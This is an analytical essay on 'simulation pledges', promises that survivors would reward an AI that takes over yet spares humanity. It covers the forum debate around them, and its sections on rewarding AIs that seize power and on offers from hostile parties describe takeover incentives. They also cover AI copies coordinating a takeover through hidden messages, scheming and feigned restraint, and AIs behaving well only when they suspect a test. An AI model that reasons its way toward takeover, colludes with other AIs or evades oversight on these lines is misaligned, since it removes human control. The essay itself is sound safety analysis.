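A simulation pledge takes a minute to write and might one day help persuade an AI to spare billions of people, so its supporters regard it as cheap insurance. Matolcsi, who hopes that an AI will read his own promise in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, encouraged readers to make the same one. The argument has five premises:

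1. Humanity may keep control of advanced AI.
2. An AI that takes over may treat pledges as evidence of what people do in the worlds where they keep control.
3. The promised share of resources is tiny.
4. Making a pledge takes almost no effort today.
5. Pledging has no serious side effects.

Soares's doubts about humanity's chances matter for the deal as a whole but are hardly a reason not to pledge. If people fail to keep control, nobody will have to honor the pledge, and making it will have taken each person a minute.

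The promised share is tiny only if many people contribute. Matolcsi estimates that 80 people's equal shares of the universe would just cover a year's delay if humanity won half of all worlds. If a million people pledged and nobody else contributed, each would have to give about one part in 12,500 of their share. If only a thousand did, each would have to give 8 percent. Matolcsi seems to accept this, since he has said he would spend a significant fraction of his own resources if necessary.

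### What an AI could learn from a pledge

The AI can't see the worlds where people kept control, so it has to guess what they do there. It will already know a great deal about people, including how often they keep promises that have become inconvenient. A pledge matters only if it adds to this knowledge. Pledging takes almost no effort, so people who would never keep the pledge can make it as easily as people who would. A promise that required some sacrifice now would be better evidence, but it would be harder to make.

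A pledge is most informative about worlds that branched off after somebody made it, because the same person made the same promise there. For older branches and alien civilizations, an AI has to infer that if people here thought of the deal, others probably did too. Matolcsi expects this inference to be easy because he considers the idea natural. He says many people have already proposed some form of it, and he thinks any civilization that was unsure of its own success could come up with it. But if the idea is that natural, an AI could think of it without reading anyone's pledge.

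Even good evidence may not change what the AI does. A reward of 10 planets outweighs the loss of one only if the AI's credence that it is in a simulation where it would be rewarded exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. With a reward of 20 planets, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. The credences in this table are invented, and the pledges are assumed to raise each by one percentage point.

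| Credence without pledges | Credence with pledges | Reward of 10 planets | Reward of 20 planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | Refuses either way | Accepts only with pledges |
| 5% | 6% | Refuses either way | Accepts either way |
| 9% | 10% | Accepts only with pledges | Accepts either way |
| 12% | 13% | Accepts either way | Accepts either way |

With ten planets on offer, the pledges change the decision of an AI that starts at 9 percent but not of one that starts at 5 percent. To reach the threshold, the AI at 9 percent needs evidence that is only about 1 percent more likely if it is in a paying simulation than if it isn't, while the AI at 5 percent needs evidence that is 90 percent more likely. A few forum comments might persuade the AI at 9 percent, but it is hard to see how they could persuade the other.

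Doubling the reward would win over an AI at 5 percent without any pledge. Survivors could set the amount later, so a larger reward can partly replace a pledge made now. It can't replace the pledge entirely, because the AI has to expect the larger reward when it decides, and no amount would sway an AI that had never considered the possibility.

A pledge might also influence an AI through its learned habits. *a very simple model of ai dealmaking* describes two ways promising an AI compensation could make it behave better. The promise increases what the AI can expect to gain by complying. It also makes defiance less like human behavior, because people usually behave better towards someone who has offered them a credible deal, and AIs learn from what people write. The model is about AIs still working for their developers. If the second effect persisted after a takeover, a pledge could sway an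 AI that never calculated its odds of being in a simulation, but only if the AI thought the offer was sincere.

### Can a promise bind the people who would have to keep it?

Matolcsi made his promise because he expects his motives to change once he and his friends are safe. A million years after humanity has won, he may be a total utilitarian who sees no point in giving up ten planets to save one. He described the commitment as his current self yelling at his future self to bail people out anyway.

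One commenter replied that nothing people can do today counts as a commitment, because it would have no hold on them later. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi thought the example supported him. He thinks the adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise of only one part in 100 million of that fortune, which would be $10 for a billionaire. Another commenter had known some adults to make such commitments to themselves, but wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

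The $10 version may make the promise look easier to keep than it is, because it assumes that all of humanity contributes. A small group of pledgers would each owe much more. Survivors could also break the promise without facing anyone they had let down. If they never ran the simulations, no simulated AI would exist to complain, and the AIs in lost worlds would already have made their choices. One advantage of a public pledge over a child's private vow is that other survivors may remember it and ask whether it was kept.

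The commenter who raised the comic books accepted that survivors might keep the bargain out of moral uncertainty, in case they owed something to their former selves, but doubted that they would see it that way. The commenter also asked why a person's earlier self should overrule a later one who knows more about which world is real. Another participant answered with the case of the stranded traveller and the driver. Survivors of the AI transition are like the traveller after reaching town. They will keep the bargain if they think it right to act as they would have wanted beforehand, whether or not they promised to.

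A formal model shows why it matters that the AI believes the promise. In *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider someone who wants to give a task to an AI that may be misaligned. That person can't punish the AI, but can test it in simulated versions of the task without letting it know whether the current one is real. If the person commits to a testing plan, the tests can both expose a misaligned AI and discipline its behavior in the real task, and enough tests can make either effect as strong as desired. Without that commitment, the tests can still expose a misaligned AI, but this helps only someone who can still decide whether to deploy it. A simulation-based deal has to discipline an AI that is already beyond human control, so the AI's belief in the promise matters much more.

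### How strong should the promise be?

Buck Shlegeris advised Matolcsi against committing to the scheme. He suggested promising only to think carefully about the argument once the danger had passed, and to carry out the scheme if it still seemed good. Matolcsi worried that this would give his future self too easy an excuse to back out, because once he was safe he might decide that he had been a total utilitarian all along.

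He settled on a compromise. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he promises to remember how frightening it was not to know the outcome. He will then argue for the scheme and help pay for it, provided that nobody has found a serious new objection and it requires giving up only a small part of the universe. He invited others who worry about AI killing everyone to make a similarly vague promise, or at least to say they agree with his.

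The word "unknown" makes Matolcsi's promise stronger than the one Shlegeris proposed. People already know the utilitarian case against paying, so Matolcsi couldn't later use it as an excuse. New evidence that the scheme invited extortion would release him. But the promise is also vague, so an AI can learn less from it, because the AI has to guess how these conditions will turn out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI would have a 20 percent credence in being in a paying simulation if it were sure that survivors kept their word. If it thought Matolcsi's kind of promise had a 60 percent chance of leading to payment, its credence would be 12 percent, enough to accept an offer of ten planets for one. If it gave Shlegeris's kind a 40 percent chance, its credence would be 8 percent, which is too low. A reward of 20 planets would be enough in both cases. One commenter thought that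 an AI with no idea whether people would follow through might assume even odds and accept anyway. In this example, its credence would then be 10 percent, just above the threshold for the ten-planet offer.

Greenblatt thinks that committing in advance matters only under fairly narrow conditions. The person must care much less about other worlds than about their own, since someone who cares about them equally will want to save lost worlds anyway and can decide to do so later. The person must also follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. For such a person, making the promise is evidence that others in the same position are making it too, and one of them may turn out to be the rescuer. They have to commit before surviving, because afterward they no longer need good news about rescue. A causal reasoner gains nothing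 from other civilizations by promising, because the promise can't cause them to do the same, and an updateless reasoner will keep the bargain later without having promised.

Those conditions concern a promise's effect on distant civilizations, but a pledge can also influence an AI in this world, because the AI can read it. Even someone who considers only the causal effects of their actions has a reason to publish a pledge if they are afraid of dying. They may have no reason to honor it later, though, and a clever AI would notice that. Greenblatt does think it useful to make clear roughly what people would reward, so that AIs can predict it more easily. People can settle the details later, since the deal depends on them choosing well in the worlds where they win.

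### Blackmail

Shlegeris's main reason for caution was that acausal trade is "potentially really scary". If a civilization promises to give up resources to save human lives, others who can predict its behavior may find it profitable to put lives in danger. Paying ransoms creates the same problem, since each payment makes the next kidnapping more attractive.

The risk of a pledge depends on its terms. An AI might be able to build its factories on Mars and lose nothing by leaving the Earth alone. A flat reward of ten planets would give it no reason to pretend otherwise, because it would get the same reward either way. But Matolcsi would give more to an AI that expected to lose more through delay. An AI that anticipated this might do better by rewriting itself to be impatient. Survivors could refuse to compensate it for preferences it had adopted to get a larger reward, but if they had promised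 to cover an AI's losses without exception, refusing would break that promise.

A promise to save people wherever they are could also tempt others to create people in order to threaten them. Under the debate's definition of a threat, survivors could compensate an AI that would have killed people for its own purposes and still refuse one that endangered people only to get compensation. But they would need to tell the two apart, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Matolcsi accepted that blackmail was a good reason not to make a blanket commitment.

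More general work on bargaining gives reasons both to wait and to start early. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni 2023) discusses commitment races, in which each side hurries to commit first so that the other has to give way. In the comments, a reader asked why people couldn't leave such problems to future AIs, which should be better at solving them. DiGiovanni replied that an AI could be very capable in general and still handle commitment races badly, and that people might make poor commitments and build them into early systems. But people may need to start early to make cooperative commitments credible in time, though DiGiovanni was unsure how much this mattered.

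How hard a promise is to undo therefore matters more than how early people make it. A forum comment with an escape clause commits its author to almost nothing. Training an AI to honor the deal whatever it later learned would be far more dangerous, because its makers might discover a flaw in the deal only when they could no longer correct it.

### People in the simulated worlds

The simulations could harm many more people than live in any one lost world. Matolcsi has suggested running as many as a million of them, which would hold 8 quadrillion people if each held 8 billion with experiences like ours. If the AI killed everyone in one in a thousand of the simulations, 8 trillion people would die.

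The deal doesn't necessarily require many simulations. A consistent reasoner cares only about the total reward, so survivors could reduce the harm by running very few. Each extra simulation run to persuade a less consistent reasoner puts another simulated population at risk, unless the people in it have no experiences.

Matolcsi, who prefers that option, points out that he knows he is conscious but an AI can't know that he is. If this is right, a pledge to use only figures without experiences needn't weaken the offer, because the AI couldn't check whether the people around it felt anything. The pledge would weaken the offer if such figures behaved differently from real people in ways an AI could detect.

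If the simulations had to contain conscious people, the afterlife he has in mind for them might not be enough, since he acknowledges that some people think certain harms can't be compensated. Simulators might also struggle to guarantee that the people they created would be grateful without interfering with their free will. Greenblatt doubts that running simulations for this purpose is acceptable at all by ordinary moral standards.

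Matolcsi's revised pledge applies only if keeping it would mean giving up nothing more than a small share of the universe, so it would not bind survivors who had come to think the simulations cruel. Under a simpler promise to run the simulations, those survivors would have to choose between keeping their word and doing what they thought right. Pledgers can avoid the problem by promising to reward AIs that spare people and leaving open whether anyone will be simulated.

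### Rewarding AIs that seize power

A pledge that rewards an AI for sparing people after a takeover also rewards the takeover, because an AI that never tries to seize power never gets the chance to spare anyone. If only an AI that takes over can earn the ten planets, the pledge gives a well-behaved AI that wants planets a reason to misbehave.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith writes that any reward for good behavior must improve the AI's best non-rogue option more than its best rogue option. The basic simulation-based deal fails this test because it makes a simulated takeover more rewarding and offers nothing to an AI that stays under human control.

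The deal could also weaken an existing deterrent. A misaligned AI may hold back today because it suspects that an opportunity to escape is a test. In the model by Chen and colleagues, this kind of uncertainty keeps the AI from misbehaving in the real task. If the AI has read that some simulators reward a takeover followed by mercy, the possibility that it is in a simulation gives it less reason to hold back.

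Matolcsi recognized this and proposed an extra rule. It applies when the simulators see a highly capable AI deliberately decide not to scheme and let its makers train it to share human goals. The simulators would save a copy of it from before the training changed its values, revive that copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that had taken over and then handed power to a successor with human goals. He also thinks that people who succeed should give the AIs working for them planets, or even percentages of the universe, in return for their work.

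Matolcsi's rule would remove the bonus for conquest inside a simulation if the reward for restraint were also at least as large as the one for sparing people. But an AI that wants everything would still be tempted to take over in base reality, where it can get far more by winning than people are likely to give it for cooperating. The rule also covers only AIs that consider scheming and decide against it. An AI that never wanted power doesn't need the incentive, but one that wanted the reward might pretend to have been tempted.

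Developers could make a more direct promise to an AI still under their control, because both sides live in the same world. Carlsmith suggests that they could commit now to reward an AI later, once better tools let them work out what it wanted and whether it had cooperated. This promise and Matolcsi's offer both depend on the AI believing in a future reward, but Carlsmith's rewards the AI for preventing a takeover, which would also save everything beyond the Earth. A simulation pledge that mentioned only sparing humans after a takeover would encourage the less valuable behavior, so pledgers should promise at least as much to an AI that doesn't take over.

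### Offers from hostile parties

The deal relies on AIs being open to rewards from strangers. That openness could also help AIs cooperate in a takeover, even if most of them wanted only a good score on their own tasks. Redwood Research describes how one ambitious copy could promise the others a reward for helping, perhaps in a hidden message. The others would have reason to believe the promise if a takeover looked likely to succeed.

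Human pledges might encourage this way of thinking, though probably not by much. Højmark and colleagues needed thousands of documents to change what a model believed about its grader, and only a handful of people have pledged. Hostile parties can also make offers whether or not anyone publishes a friendly one. But if supporters produced enough text to make AIs think of simulators during a takeover, they might also make those AIs more receptive to other distant parties that offer rewards.

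Developers may find it hard to separate the two. *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* argues that an AI's readiness to follow distant incentives would be hard to detect and remove, and that it would be more likely to develop where those incentives don't conflict with the ones its developers provide. A pledge to reward mercy creates no such conflict, since no developer would penalize an AI for planning to be merciful.

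Redwood Research proposes training several copies of an AI in situations the copies can't tell apart, with rewards designed by different people, and deploying only the copy whose rewards came from the developers. Developers could also make the AI more confident that they will stay in charge, but this could give it false beliefs and make it worse at its work. Lying about rewards may also fail once AIs learn continually from their own experience, because they would probably find out and stop trusting later offers. That would be especially damaging to a simulation pledge, which an AI can only take on trust.

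Public pledges could do harm before a takeover, by making one more likely, but could help only after one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover by an AI that would otherwise kill everyone. If a campaign of pledges raised the chance that this AI would spare people by 1 in 1,000, it would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving humanity. But if the campaign also made AIs more open to hostile offers, and so raised the chance of such a takeover by more than about 1 in 5,000, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. The break-even point would be lower than that, because each extra takeover would also deprive humanity of its future beyond the Earth.

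## Does talk of such deals give false reassurance?

Pledges could also raise the risk of a takeover, because people who read them may worry less about AI if they think it would spare them. Critics complain that people believe in the deals because they want to, that a promise of mercy makes takeover sound tolerable, and that this kind of hope weakens the effort to prevent one. Each complaint could be true without the others. For example, the argument for the deals could make people careless even if it is sound, and it could be sound even if some people accept it out of wishful thinking.

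### Wishful thinking

In his 2022 essay, Soares describes people who picture happy humans living beside a paperclip maximizer and then look for a reason to expect it. He thinks they should start by asking what would produce the most paperclips. Talk of logical bargains makes the mistake easier because it hides which step the conclusion depends on. A commenter on Soares's later essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, said that arguments of this type amount to giving up. The commenter thought that people turn to helpful aliens once they have lost hope of solving the problem themselves, and that what they do now hardly affects whether the aliens will help.

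A motive for believing something isn't evidence against it, and Soares later conceded several points to Matolcsi and Greenblatt. The deal's defenders don't forecast a comfortable outcome. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive on average, with about a 25 percent chance that it would kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone would compensate them. A slight reason might not be enough if the AIs were impatient, were racing one another or failed to act on it, so Greenblatt lowers the estimate to about 70 percent. Even then, the takeover itself could kill a great many people.

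Motivated reasoning can also make people too gloomy. In the discussion of Soares's later essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that most people care more about their families than about distant galaxies. A speaker who cares mostly about the galaxies therefore benefits from the claim that AI will kill everyone, because it frightens listeners into supporting the work the speaker wants done. Shulman argued that such a speaker should check the claim as carefully as they would check an inconvenient one, and that repeating it while believing it false would be deceptive.

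Soares denied misleading people. He said his essay was only about what an AI wholly indifferent to humans would do, and he wasn't confident that humanity would get nothing. But he confirmed that he hadn't thought much about how people might survive a takeover, because a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo mattered little to him compared with losing everything else. He may still be right to be pessimistic, but this is a reason to give his forecast of human deaths less weight than his views on questions he has studied closely.

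### Making takeover sound acceptable

Habryka objected most to the phrase "the AI will leave you alone". Habryka said that even if the deal worked, the AI would take apart and rebuild nearly everything within reach. People would have no power over what happened to them, and some might survive only in a form that made it hard to say whether they had died. Habryka thinks people need to understand that losing control would be an enormous atrocity before they hear that a rescue might follow.

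Habryka compared the deal to a promise to run simulations of the early Earth in which everyone survives. Someone who made that promise could say nobody needs to fear AI, because most copies of each person will be in the simulations. The same trick would settle a dispute about how fast AI will improve, since someone who expects slow progress could promise to simulate many worlds where progress is slow. Such claims might be technically correct, but they would mislead listeners about what was going on.

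Greenblatt replied that the deal could change what an AI does in base reality. If it worked, people on the original Earth who would otherwise have died would live, which ordinary morality counts as saving lives. The simulations in Habryka's example would save no one on the original Earth. This answers the comparison well, but the phrase "leave you alone" is still misleading.

Greenblatt also concluded that these arguments should make people with ordinary moral views somewhat less worried about takeover, a conclusion Habryka would resist. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a takeover and has assumed that it would kill everyone. If she accepts Greenblatt's estimate that half of people would die, her estimate of her own risk of being killed falls from 30 to 15 percent. That is a large drop, but a 15 percent risk is hardly reassuring. Only part of the drop comes from deals,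 because Greenblatt's estimate also allows for AIs that care slightly about people for their own reasons.

Someone can believe that an AI might spare people without finding AI takeover acceptable. Greenblatt, who cares mostly about the long-term future, considers takeover worse than human extinction from something like an engineered disease. After such an extinction, primates or other related animals would probably evolve into another intelligent species, and Greenblatt would rather leave the future to them than to the AI.

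The two disagreed, without citing any survey, about how other people would see the matter. Greenblatt doubted that most would find it extremely bad if an AI took the rest of the universe but eventually left humans in control of the solar system. Habryka thought that nearly everyone wants to be a good steward of humanity's future. Habryka said that a few billion deaths amount to a few decades of population growth, and that the end of that future would be vastly worse.

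In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi says that the plan is not a surefire defense and that violence during a takeover could be especially deadly. But the title sounds like a guarantee, and someone who sees only the title could easily come away with the message that Habryka objects to.

### A multiplier on success

Habryka pointed out that people who win nowhere have nothing to trade. Trade only multiplies whatever success people have already had, so a person who wants humanity to control as much of the future as possible should do the same prevention work as before. Habryka found it hard to see how the argument could change what anyone does today. Matolcsi largely agreed that working out the details was probably not a top priority, and that people should try to win as much as they can, partly so they have more to bargain with.

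On this account, complacency undermines the deal because people who relax in the hope of being rescued make rescuers fewer. But this matters little unless rescuers are already scarce. Suppose survivors give the AI one part in a million of their resources, and the AI loses one part in 100 million by delaying for a year. If complacency lowers the share of worlds that people win from 70 to 69 percent, the AI's expected gain is still more than 200 times its expected loss.

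The multiplier argument offers little protection against complacency for someone who mainly wants to save the people now alive. The better the deal works, the fewer of those people a takeover would kill, and the less they would gain by preventing one. Someone who wants humanity to reach other galaxies has almost as much reason to prevent a takeover as they would without a deal, because the AI would still keep nearly everything.

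### Weak arguments and strong ones

Soares's warning may have been meant to prevent false hope, but it could also have left readers too pessimistic. Matolcsi was frustrated that Soares's 2022 essay had become the best-known one on the subject, because it spends pages on schemes weaker than Matolcsi's own. The forum had featured the essay prominently, and Habryka had praised it and sent it to many people.

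Greenblatt thinks that anyone who rebuts a bad argument should explain the limits of the rebuttal, particularly if a stronger argument sounds similar, and shouldn't imply that the rebuttal is strong evidence against the bad argument's conclusion. He accused Soares of breaking both rules in both essays, and made the same complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who shares many of Soares's views. Yudkowsky had argued that superintelligent AIs would not spare the Earth even a little sunlight.

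Habryka replied that Soares was answering a different question, and had meant only that people who expect to lose control of AI shouldn't become more hopeful because of game theory. Habryka also thought it more important to rebut the weak arguments, because those were the ones meant to change what people did. Greenblatt doubted that many people in AI safety were working on elaborate decision-theory schemes, and thought the essay mostly affected how people felt about their chances. Greenblatt compared Habryka's position to saying that it is more important to rebut bad arguments against AI risk than good ones, because the bad ones sway more people.

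Soares's opening supports Greenblatt's reading, because it rejects the suggestion that an AI would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies, a tiny share of the universe. Habryka accepted that a section on the stronger argument would have improved the essay, and drafted one. In the draft, Soares's side of the dialogue grants that survivors might buy a planet in a doomed world, but points out that they would then own less in total.

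Matolcsi predicted that a poll would show most readers took the essay to mean that no simulation argument would save them or their families. Shulman suggested asking language models standing in for human readers. This would be quick but not very convincing as a substitute for asking the readers themselves.

### Telling parents about a cheap measure

Matolcsi criticizes people who warn parents that AI could kill their children but wouldn't give up resources to save them. He is referring to Soares and Yudkowsky, who he says put the risk above 90 percent. If their real objection to the deal is that survivors would have better uses for the resources, he thinks they should tell parents that a promise requiring few resources could make these deaths much less likely, but that they don't want to make it.

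In the discussion, Matolcsi went further, saying that people who wouldn't give up one part in 100 million to save the children lose the right to appeal to anyone's feelings about those children. Shulman strongly agreed. Matolcsi respected utilitarians who openly care mostly about the distant future, and he didn't object to Habryka as long as Habryka didn't use the emotional argument.

The demand is fair if a critic believes the deal would work and objects only to spending resources on it. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Habryka came close to that position, accepting that an ordinary acausal trade could work but doubting that it was a good use of the resources. A critic who expects the deal to fail has no easy measure to mention, just as a doctor needn't tell patients about a remedy she considers useless. Soares has made both objections,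 so how much he owes parents depends on which matters more to him.

Soares defended leaving such possibilities out of ordinary conversation. Drivers tell passengers to wear seatbelts without adding that some exotic theory might make everyone immortal, and people who believe in an afterlife still warn friends about lethal dangers. He was often willing to mention that aliens might buy people's stored minds, but he didn't think he had to every time.

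The comparison works better for stored minds than for Matolcsi's proposal. Most people would probably regard having their body destroyed and their mind sold to aliens as something close to death. But if the deal worked as Matolcsi hopes, their children would grow up on Earth. A parent would want to know about that outcome if it were at all likely, so the disagreement is about how likely it is.

The two sides also count deaths differently. Soares said he would not count people as having survived if an AI replaced humanity with an improved imitation. Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent. It counts copying a person's mind as death only if they would reject the way it was done on reflection. Two forecasters who expected the same events could therefore report very different death tolls.

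### Honest public wording

Paul Christiano, whom both Matolcsi and Greenblatt cite, was less certain than Soares in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, not 99 percent. He estimated that an AI would gain only a trillionth to a billionth more resources by killing people, so even a slight preference for or against keeping them alive would matter more than the resources. Humanity would gladly spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about, such as respecting gods who almost certainly don't exist.

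The main dangers Christiano saw were AIs fighting one another for resources, weaker AIs killing people to win, and AIs with goals that conflict with human survival. He considered the risk unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 percent, so the exact figure didn't much change how worried he was.

Matolcsi endorsed a public statement by Christiano along these lines. He also suggested that advocates emphasize the prospect of AI ruling over people more, which is easier to defend than a prediction that everyone will die. Greenblatt offered Habryka a version of the statement that replaced the 50 percent with "a high probability". He added the loss of humanity's future after Habryka complained that it was missing. The table paraphrases the main alternatives.

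| Message | What it conveys well | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Literally everyone you know will die (Habryka) | The scale of the disaster | Presents a disputed forecast as certain |
| A takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions, is irreversible, and is probably a mistake even if it doesn't (Christiano) | Uncertainty about deaths, and a reason to object even if people live | Listeners may take 50 percent as the chance of a takeover |
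| A takeover would end humanity's control over its future and has a high probability of killing billions (Greenblatt) | Both kinds of loss | "High" could mean 30 percent or 95 percent |
| There is a relatively big chance that your children will die in an AI-related disaster (Matolcsi) | The danger to people now alive | Leaves out everything else humanity would lose |
| The AI will leave you alone (the phrase Habryka rejects) | The best result that the deal aims for | Leaves out the fighting, the odds and the loss of the future |

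Greenblatt's amended wording is the most complete, and Christiano's number would make it clearer. An accurate short version would be that *if* AI takes over, people will permanently lose control of their future, and that some researchers put the chance of billions of deaths at around half while others put it much higher. Christiano and Greenblatt both give a figure of 50 percent, but for different things. Christiano's is the chance of a disaster that kills billions, while Greenblatt's is the average share of people who die, which combines the chance that everyone dies with outcomes in which fewer do.

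Blunt wording has confused at least one reader. A commenter under Soares's later essay had believed that nearly everyone in the field put the chance of an unaligned AI causing extinction above 90 percent. After reading the replies, the commenter was surprised by how much people disagreed and no longer knew whether those who quoted a "probability of doom" meant extinction, loss of control or bad outcomes in general.

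### How much complacency would outweigh a pledge?

The break-even test for pledges that invite hostile offers also works for complacency, if it accounts for how much of the loss is prevented when the AI spares people. Let *P* be the chance of a takeover, and suppose that without the pledge the AI would then kill everyone. Let *a* be how much the pledge raises the chance that it spares people, *s* the share of the total loss that sparing them would prevent, and *d* how much complacency raises the chance of a takeover.

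If the total loss from a takeover counts as 1, the expected loss without the pledge is *P*. With the pledge, it is (*P* + *d*)(1 − *as*). The pledge therefore helps when

*Pas* > *d*(1 − *as*)

If the chance of a takeover is 30 percent and a pledge raises the chance of mercy by one percentage point, the added risk from complacency that the pledge can offset depends on *s*. Someone who cares mostly about the people now alive might set *s* at 0.9, in which case the pledge helps as long as complacency raises the risk of takeover by less than about 0.27 percentage points. If they care mostly about what people could do with the rest of the universe, they might set *s* at one in a million, which lowers the limit to about 3 in a billion. Even one in a million may be too high for someone who values all planets equally, since the AI would leave people with one planet out of more than a billion trillion.

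For scale, the last column shows how many careers like Soares's would have to disappear before the harm outweighed the benefit. It uses Greenblatt's rough figure, from the argument about Soares's career, that a takeover would be one in 10 billion more likely if Soares had never been born.

| Share of the loss prevented (*s*) | Largest tolerable rise in takeover risk | Equivalent number of careers |
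|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 percentage points | 27 million |
| 0.1 | 0.03 percentage points | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 3 in a million | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 in a billion | 30 |

One career could have a much larger effect. If the effect were 1,000 times as large, the first row would fall to 27,000 careers and the last to about seven months of one 20-year career. Someone with the values in the last row would then have reason to oppose a pledge that distracted one capable researcher for a year.

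Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to pledge. If complacency raised the chance of a takeover by one in a million, the person in the first row would find the pledge well worth making, because the harm would be about 1/2,700 of the limit. For the person in the last row, the harm would be more than 300 times the limit. Many people hold a mixture of these values. Someone who gave even a tenth of the weight to saving people now alive would be close to the second row, if they could compare the two kinds of loss on one scale.

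One percentage point probably overstates the pledge's effect. A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the total chance that an AI would spare people because of trade with humans in other branches at about 1 percent, and pledges made now could account for only part of that. If they accounted for a hundredth of it, every limit in the table would fall by a factor of about 100, to roughly 27 in a million for the person in the first row.

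People can use the calculation to decide whether to promote a pledge, but it doesn't justify misleading anyone about their chances. Someone who decided a campaign would do more harm than good could stay out of it and still answer honestly when a parent asked whether an AI might let their children live.

### Is anyone becoming complacent?

Neither critics nor supporters of simulation-based deals offer direct evidence on whether hearing about such deals makes people do less to prevent a takeover. Any value of *d*, including zero, is therefore a guess.

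The deal's best-known defenders still treat AI takeover as a serious danger. Matolcsi urged readers to keep trying to prevent one in the normal way. One commenter under Soares's later essay first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, and later lowered it to perhaps 20 percent. The commenter gave trade as one reason for this relative optimism, but called it "totally insane" to depend on trade. Redwood Research likewise advises that lowering one's estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover from 90 percent to 10 percent shouldn't much change what one does.

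But these people already spend much of their time thinking about AI risk, so they may be the least likely to relax. Donors, officials and students choosing a career have more alternatives, and may know the idea only from a headline. Researchers could randomly assign such people to read Matolcsi's essay, a version with a prominent warning about the deal's limits, or an unrelated text, and then compare how much of a small payment each group gave to AI safety work. That would be better evidence than asking people how worried they felt.

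## How much effort, if any, should the idea get?

A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* objected that by the time people have vast resources and superintelligent help, the dangerous period will already be over. Matolcsi replied that people can promise now what they will do if they succeed. The objection does apply to most of the work in his proposal, because people could do it only after surviving that period.

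### Which tasks can wait?

| Task | Can it wait until people have safely built advanced AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a statement | No | An AI that takes over has to find it before deciding what to do with people |
| Persuading institutions to endorse a statement | No | The endorsement also has to be public before a takeover |
| Studying acausal cooperation | Partly | Survivors can work out terms of trade, but developers are already shaping how AIs reason |
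| Setting rewards | Yes | Survivors will know more about their own luck and about what AIs want |
| Building simulations | Yes | Nobody can build convincing ones yet |

Work on the exact rewards is the easiest to postpone, and deciding now whether an AI should get two planets or three for scanned brains is probably wasted effort. The figure of ten planets is only a placeholder. Greenblatt expects that the scheme as written probably wouldn't work, partly because the reward is wrong, and that people will later find a much better scheme.

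The offer has to be stated before any AI takeover, because an AI that takes over won't be able to read what people write later in worlds where humanity survived. But Matolcsi's essay has been online since September 2024, so an AI can already find a detailed version of the offer. Greenblatt thanked him for writing it "so I didn't have to". Further statements can show that more people would honor the deal, but they add less than the first clear explanation did.

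An AI could have more reason to trust a deal that an institution endorsed. A government or a leading AI company is more likely than a forum commenter to control resources after a successful transition, and it can keep a record of its promises for future leaders. But getting the endorsement could take months and would use up attention that advocates need for other requests. An official with one hour for AI safety this year, for example, would spend it hearing about simulated worlds instead of those requests. An institution could avoid much of this effort by promising only to look back at how AIs behaved and reward the ones that acted well.

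It is harder to say how much effort the study of acausal cooperation should get, because some mistakes could become permanent. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, wrote in the discussion of the essay that he no longer fully endorsed it and was even more opposed to building it into AIs. If an AI that follows the theory would always judge it the right one to follow, the AI would never abandon it, even if people later found a better theory.

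### How the participants rank it

None of the main participants argued that simulation-based deals should be a top priority. Habryka found them interesting and favored people thinking about them. Shlegeris would leave the decision until after the danger has passed. Matolcsi thought the idea deserved an essay and a personal promise, and committed to reporting within two weeks whether he had found a significant flaw in the plan. Greenblatt defended the logic of an insurance pool at length, but didn't advocate one and didn't know whether it would be worth the resources.

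The commenter who gave a 30 percent chance that such trades would largely save humanity didn't think working out insurance schemes was very important or urgent. But the commenter thought that understanding the wider dynamics of acausal interactions, which determine whether those schemes would work, "could be very important and time-sensitive".

AIs that respond to distant parties could respond to hostile ones, and an AI that makes a bad commitment early might be unable to undo it. There is therefore a case for urgent research on when AIs start to reason this way, even for someone who expects Matolcsi's offer to fail.

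One person can start such research. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) presents part of a project from MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. A reader thought the note showed that language models have "superrational" tendencies, meaning they tend to cooperate because they expect similar reasoners to make the same choice. The reader added that different models would also need other, possibly quite advanced, abilities to cooperate successfully at a distance. Researchers could test for those abilities as new models appear, but they can't test how many alien civilizations would join an insurance pool.

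Another commenter worried that people were already putting too much thought into acausal trade, and compared the forum's theories to particle physics before 2012. Physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson. Many also expected other new particles and wrote thousands of papers about what those might be, but only the Higgs has been found. The commenter thought people may likewise be right that superintelligent AI will think in unfamiliar ways but wrong about nearly all the details, and may neglect simpler and more important topics while working them out.

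This is a better argument against building elaborate theories than against checking a few central claims. In many of the essay's 173 comments, people talked past one another. Matolcsi found that he and Soares made much more progress in private while drafting the terms of their $100 bet, because each had to state claims that a judge could assess. He recommends this method to anyone stuck in a seemingly endless debate.

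### Would a lower death toll change what people should do?

In notes for Redwood Research in September 2025, Greenblatt advised people not to do much differently if extinction looks less likely. On most views, the same advice applies to someone who comes to expect an AI to kill 25 percent of people rather than 90 percent.

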